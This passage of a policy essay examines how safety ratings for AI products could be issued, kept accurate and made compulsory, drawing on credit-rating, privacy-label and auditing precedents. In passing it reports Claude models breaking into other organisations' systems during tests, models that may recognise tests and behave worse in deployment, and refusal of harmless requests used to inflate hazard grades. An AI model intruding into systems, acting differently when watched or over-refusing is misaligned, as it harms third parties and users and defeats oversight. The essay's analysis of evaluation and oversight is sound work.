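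Scenarios give staff something to prepare for, but vivid detail can make an event seem more likely than it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people within the year. They asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although any flood in California is also a flood in North America. An issuer should therefore choose scenarios that a deployer can do something about, and not present them as forecasts.

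Conditions of use are the most practical for the home-care agency because the manager can follow them without judging probabilities. They also cover much of what she controls. SB 53 and the RAISE Act help by requiring developers of new frontier models to publish each model's intended uses and any general restrictions. The largest developers must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers may put all of this in a system card, however, so the manager might still have to search 200 pages for it. Conditions protect strangers only if deployers follow them, and the people most likely to cause a catastrophe on purpose will ignore them.

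For a small deployer, the best entry for catastrophic risk is probably a threshold followed by a condition: "This model could help skilled attackers break into well-defended computers. The version you are buying blocks most such requests. Do not connect it to systems it doesn't need." The manager can act on this by asking the vendor which safeguards are switched on and by giving the assistant access to the visiting schedule but not the payroll.

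## Who should issue a rating, and how is it kept accurate?

The home-care manager can trust a label's claim that an assistant blocks most dangerous requests only if somebody has tested the assistant and tests it again whenever it changes. The developer, an auditor it pays, an independent non-profit or a government could do this testing, but each lacks something the job requires.

| Issuer | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
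|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | High | None, since it sells the product | Can publish on release day |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Varies | Weak if the seller chooses and pays | Weeks |
| Non-profit | Public products, and whatever developers agree to show | High, but with few staff | Better, though it may need developers' goodwill | Weeks to months |
| Government | Can demand access if the law allows | Hard to hire at public salaries | Free of sellers, but not of politics | Quick to block a release, slow to write a standard |

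### Developers rating themselves

Apple's app store shows how unreliable labels can be when sellers fill in their own. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect, and it displays their answers as a privacy label. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues checked some of these labels in *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), a study of 1,759 apps from the British store. About 22% of the apps were labelled as collecting no data. Of those, 80% contained tracking software, and 69% contacted a known tracking company when first opened. Apple's rules have exceptions, so not all of these labels were false, but a shopper who relied on them would often have been misled.

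Some inaccurate labels are honest mistakes. For *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (2022), Tianshi Li and colleagues watched 12 developers create privacy labels for their own apps. The developers misread Apple's definitions and often didn't know what data the ready-made components in their apps collected. A company that builds a care assistant on somebody else's model faces much the same problem when it rates its own product.

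Even a leading AI developer can overlook its own product's failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic discovered the omission only while gathering material for METR, the non-profit evaluator. Preparing for an outside review therefore improved the company's own checks before the reviewers had found anything.

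Employees who write safety reports work for a company whose sales may depend on those reports. The blogger thezvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's reports until he resigned in October 2026. Robinson said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough, which is the kind of opinion that system cards have no section for.

### Who pays the rater

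Hiring an outside rater doesn't help much if the seller can switch to another one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit agencies to rate how likely the securities were to pay out. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it rated triple-A in 2006.

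The agencies had also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country, so the fees don't explain everything. Better evidence about the fees comes from the 1970s. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compared bonds rated by both Moody's and its rival S&P. Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings while it charged the companies issuing them and S&P still charged investors. After S&P switched to charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

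Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make them more honest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI rating scheme could copy all three changes, although repeating a measurement is harder for a chatbot's judgment than for smoke.

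Evaluators can have conflicts of interest beyond the fees they charge for ratings. Bansal and Maini (2024) warn in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that private evaluators such as Scale AI, which also sells training data, have financial interests in the results and can be biased even when they act in good faith.

Brundage and colleagues try to prevent such problems in their proposal for "frontier AI auditing", in which outside experts would examine a leading developer's confidential records as well as its models. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would audit the auditors.

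The proposal also has four levels of assurance, which describe how thoroughly auditors have checked a company, not how safe the company is. The lowest level matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the developer tells the auditor. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels unachievable for now. A buyer could mistake "Level 2" for a safety grade, so a label should use plain words such as "The tester relied on records the company chose to supply." Several of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that could gain business or influence from it, though such conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when so few people know the field.

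### METR's verdict on a "low" rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (AI acting against people's intentions) as "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) reports that the rating was "very low" in February.

Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought "low" was probably right. Their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

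A "low" rating can mean that a model can't do the damage, that it wouldn't, or that somebody would stop it. If the model can't do the damage, the rating may not hold for the next model, however good the earlier safeguards were. The reason belongs beside the rating, for example "Low, because this model can't yet carry out such an attack. Reassess for any more capable model."

METR's reviews of another chapter, on AI that automates research, also assess the grade separately from the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.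 That review was much more thorough than the October one, but it appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 by then.

For its October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review or remove any part of it. Such terms would worry readers of a product test. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed only minor wording and a point of method, not their conclusions. Readers have to take this on trust, and would never have heard of the review if Anthropic had vetoed it.

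The terms improved that month. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may publicly question these without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons, has a lower tier of access and still needs approval to publish.

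Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts quoted by CNA consider a threat to the reviewers' independence. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes. An evaluator that angered a developer could lose both. A legal right of access for approved testers would remove most of the pressure to avoid angering developers.

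### Governments as testers and referees

A government can insist on access to a model and keep it off the market. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 while officials approved customers one by one. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim (2026) welcomes the intervention but points out that nobody had defined what would make a model safe to release. Such a decision protects the public but doesn't give buyers a rating they can use. Governments also have political aims, as CAISI's treatment of Chinese models shows. And they compete with AI companies for experts. Hashim reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science.

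Governments may be more useful for punishing false claims. On 14 October 2026, eight US states each sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Associated Press, in Arab News, *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*). OpenAI responds that it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them. The states want financial penalties and orders to stop misleading safety claims (Mint, 2026, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. Florida filed a similar suit in June (EPIC, 2026, *Florida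 Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

These cases could be slow and hard to settle because "safe" has no agreed meaning. A claim such as "0.4% of hazardous questions, tested in October" would be much easier to prove false. The Associated Press notes that all the incidents in the complaints may have happened before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but the states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. A dated rating for each version would at least make clear which version was in dispute.

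### How a correct rating becomes wrong

A rating may be accurate on the day of the test and wrong a month later. Each cause needs its own remedy:

| What happens | Example | Label element or rule |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | Assistant A gets a new model in November | Version and test date, with a retest after the change |
| The deployer adds tools or instructions | The agency tells A to "always sound reassuring" | The tested configuration, and a list of changes that void the grade |
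| Questions leak into training | A has already seen the question about three missed tablets | Hidden questions, regularly replaced |
| The developer optimises for the grade | A refuses every question that mentions a tablet | A second result for harmless questions refused |
| The model suspects a test | A is more careful with testers than with clients | Tests that resemble real use, and checks on real conversations |

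Leaked test questions can raise a grade without anybody cheating, since developers collect training text from across the internet. Suppose half of the questions have leaked and Assistant B has learned safe answers to those. Its measured rate of unsafe answers drops from 1.8% to 0.9%, which raises its grade from Fair to Good on the AILuminate scale if the reference rate is 1.0%. Clients ask their own questions, so they still get unsafe answers at the old rate.

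Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express how much a question helps to tell leading models apart as:

*d* = φ(*θ* − *c*)(1 − *z*)

Here *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that developers have fully prepared for. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability. A question therefore loses its value if it leaks or if models improve until they all get it right. Hiding questions solves only the first problem, so experts have to keep writing harder ones. Esposito and Zhang argue that private testers will spend too little on this because most of the benefit goes to other people. Their argument is a good case for public funding.

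The easiest way to game a hazard grade is to make the model refuse requests. Anthropic warned in November that a model could score well on a test of suicide-related questions by refusing them all, and so fail to direct anyone to help, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company recommends also measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests. A care assistant that refused to discuss medication at all would get a good hazard grade, but worried relatives would have to go back to phoning with their questions.

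In the limitations section of its August report, Anthropic says that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, so they may behave worse in deployment than they did in the tests.

The best protection against these problems is a rating that expires automatically. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and want the finding to become invalid automatically when one of those assumptions fails. The manager's label could read, "Valid for version 4.2 with the vendor's filters on, until 1 April 2027 or the next change of model." Vendors will leave old badges on their websites, so the issuer also needs a public register that marks the grade as expired.

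Running the full test after every small update would be expensive, and a shorter test reliably catches only large changes. Suppose the issuer gives Assistant A 1,000 hidden prompts after an update and suspends its grade if it gives nine or more violating answers. If A's violation rate is still 0.4%, it would average four violating answers and have about a 2% chance of losing its grade. If the update has quadrupled the rate to 1.6%, the short test has about a 98% chance of catching the change. If the rate has doubled, that chance is about 41%. A sensible issuer might run the short test after every update, and the full 12,000-prompt test twice a year and whenever the vendor replaces the underlying model.

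The issuer can't see what a deployer changes after the sale. If the agency connects A to its medication records, only the agency knows that the product in use is no longer the one that was tested. On the label, a short list of changes that void the grade would be more useful to the manager than a technical description of the configuration.

### Should ratings be compulsory?

With voluntary ratings, vendors can choose the test on which they score best, or skip testing. Buyers in Pfeuffer's experiment judged unlabelled products about as favourably as middling ones, so a vendor with a poor product may lose nothing by skipping. A compulsory rating would put every product through the same test. Among existing proposals, Perault's fact sheet would be compulsory for developers of base models, while Singapore's information card is voluntary.

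Car safety offers some support for voluntary rating schemes. Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings since 1997, and manufacturers take part by choice because a strong rating helps to sell cars, as *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* observes. But Euro NCAP can also buy a car and crash it without asking the manufacturer. AI testers often lack that freedom because some providers prohibit benchmarking. A law voiding these prohibitions would cost small firms nothing and make it much harder for a bad product to stay unrated.

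Cost is the most practical objection to compulsory ratings. If a full test cost $30,000 (an invented figure) and a vendor needed four a year, the bill would be $120,000. A vendor with 4,000 customers could cover that by charging each $30 a year, but one with 40 customers would need $3,000 from each. Compulsory ratings might then drive out the small companies that know home care best. Public money could pay for their tests, or vendors that use the same model could share one test of it and pay only for testing what they have added.

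The standards may also not be ready. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the existing tests. Her argument is convincing for that risk, and a compulsory grade for it would be mostly guesswork. The argument applies much less to bad advice about medicines, which a pharmacist can recognise today.

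Requiring ratings can also make false assurance worse. American financial rules long required many institutions to hold highly rated securities, so they needed the high rating whether or not they believed it. In 2010 Congress told regulators to remove such references to credit ratings from their rules. A council that accepts only AI assistants rated B or higher may similarly create demand for a B from anyone willing to award one.

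On balance, the case for compulsory testing is strongest for products sold for use with patients, pupils and other people who can't easily protect themselves, and for harms that testers already know how to measure. Vendors of other products could choose whether to test, but those that didn't would have to print "not tested" where the grade would go. The law should require a current result from an approved issuer but should not specify the test questions, because developers would have years to train for any questions written into law.

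### Could a rating help abusers?

A table showing which models most readily explain how to make a nerve agent would help careful buyers, but also anyone planning an attack. Publishing the prompts that worked would be even more dangerous.

The usual reply is that grades can be public while the test details stay secret. Esposito and Zhang recommend much the same, but their reason is that publishing the questions ruins a test. They would publish the procedures so that outsiders can judge whether the test is fair. The manager needs to know who wrote the questions, when the issuer last replaced them and how it scored the answers, but she doesn't need to see the questions about nerve agents.

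This reply works well for most harms, since knowing that an assistant gives poor advice about tablets doesn't help anyone do much damage. For weapons, even a grade without details shows an attacker which model to try. A determined attacker could learn this by trying several models, so secrecy would probably hurt buyers more than it hindered attackers. The issuer could still reduce the danger by publishing only whether a product meets the minimum standard, and by giving the developer time to fix a failure before announcing it. Extra time wouldn't help with an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

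Secrecy also lets a developer look better than it is. For their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Redactions also limited what METR could publish in November about how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but only the second is about safety, and an outsider can't tell which one explains a particular redaction.

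Someone other than the developer therefore has to read the full version. Brundage and colleagues propose sending it to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator. For buyers, the issuer could add one line to the label: "The tester saw all results, including those withheld from the public."
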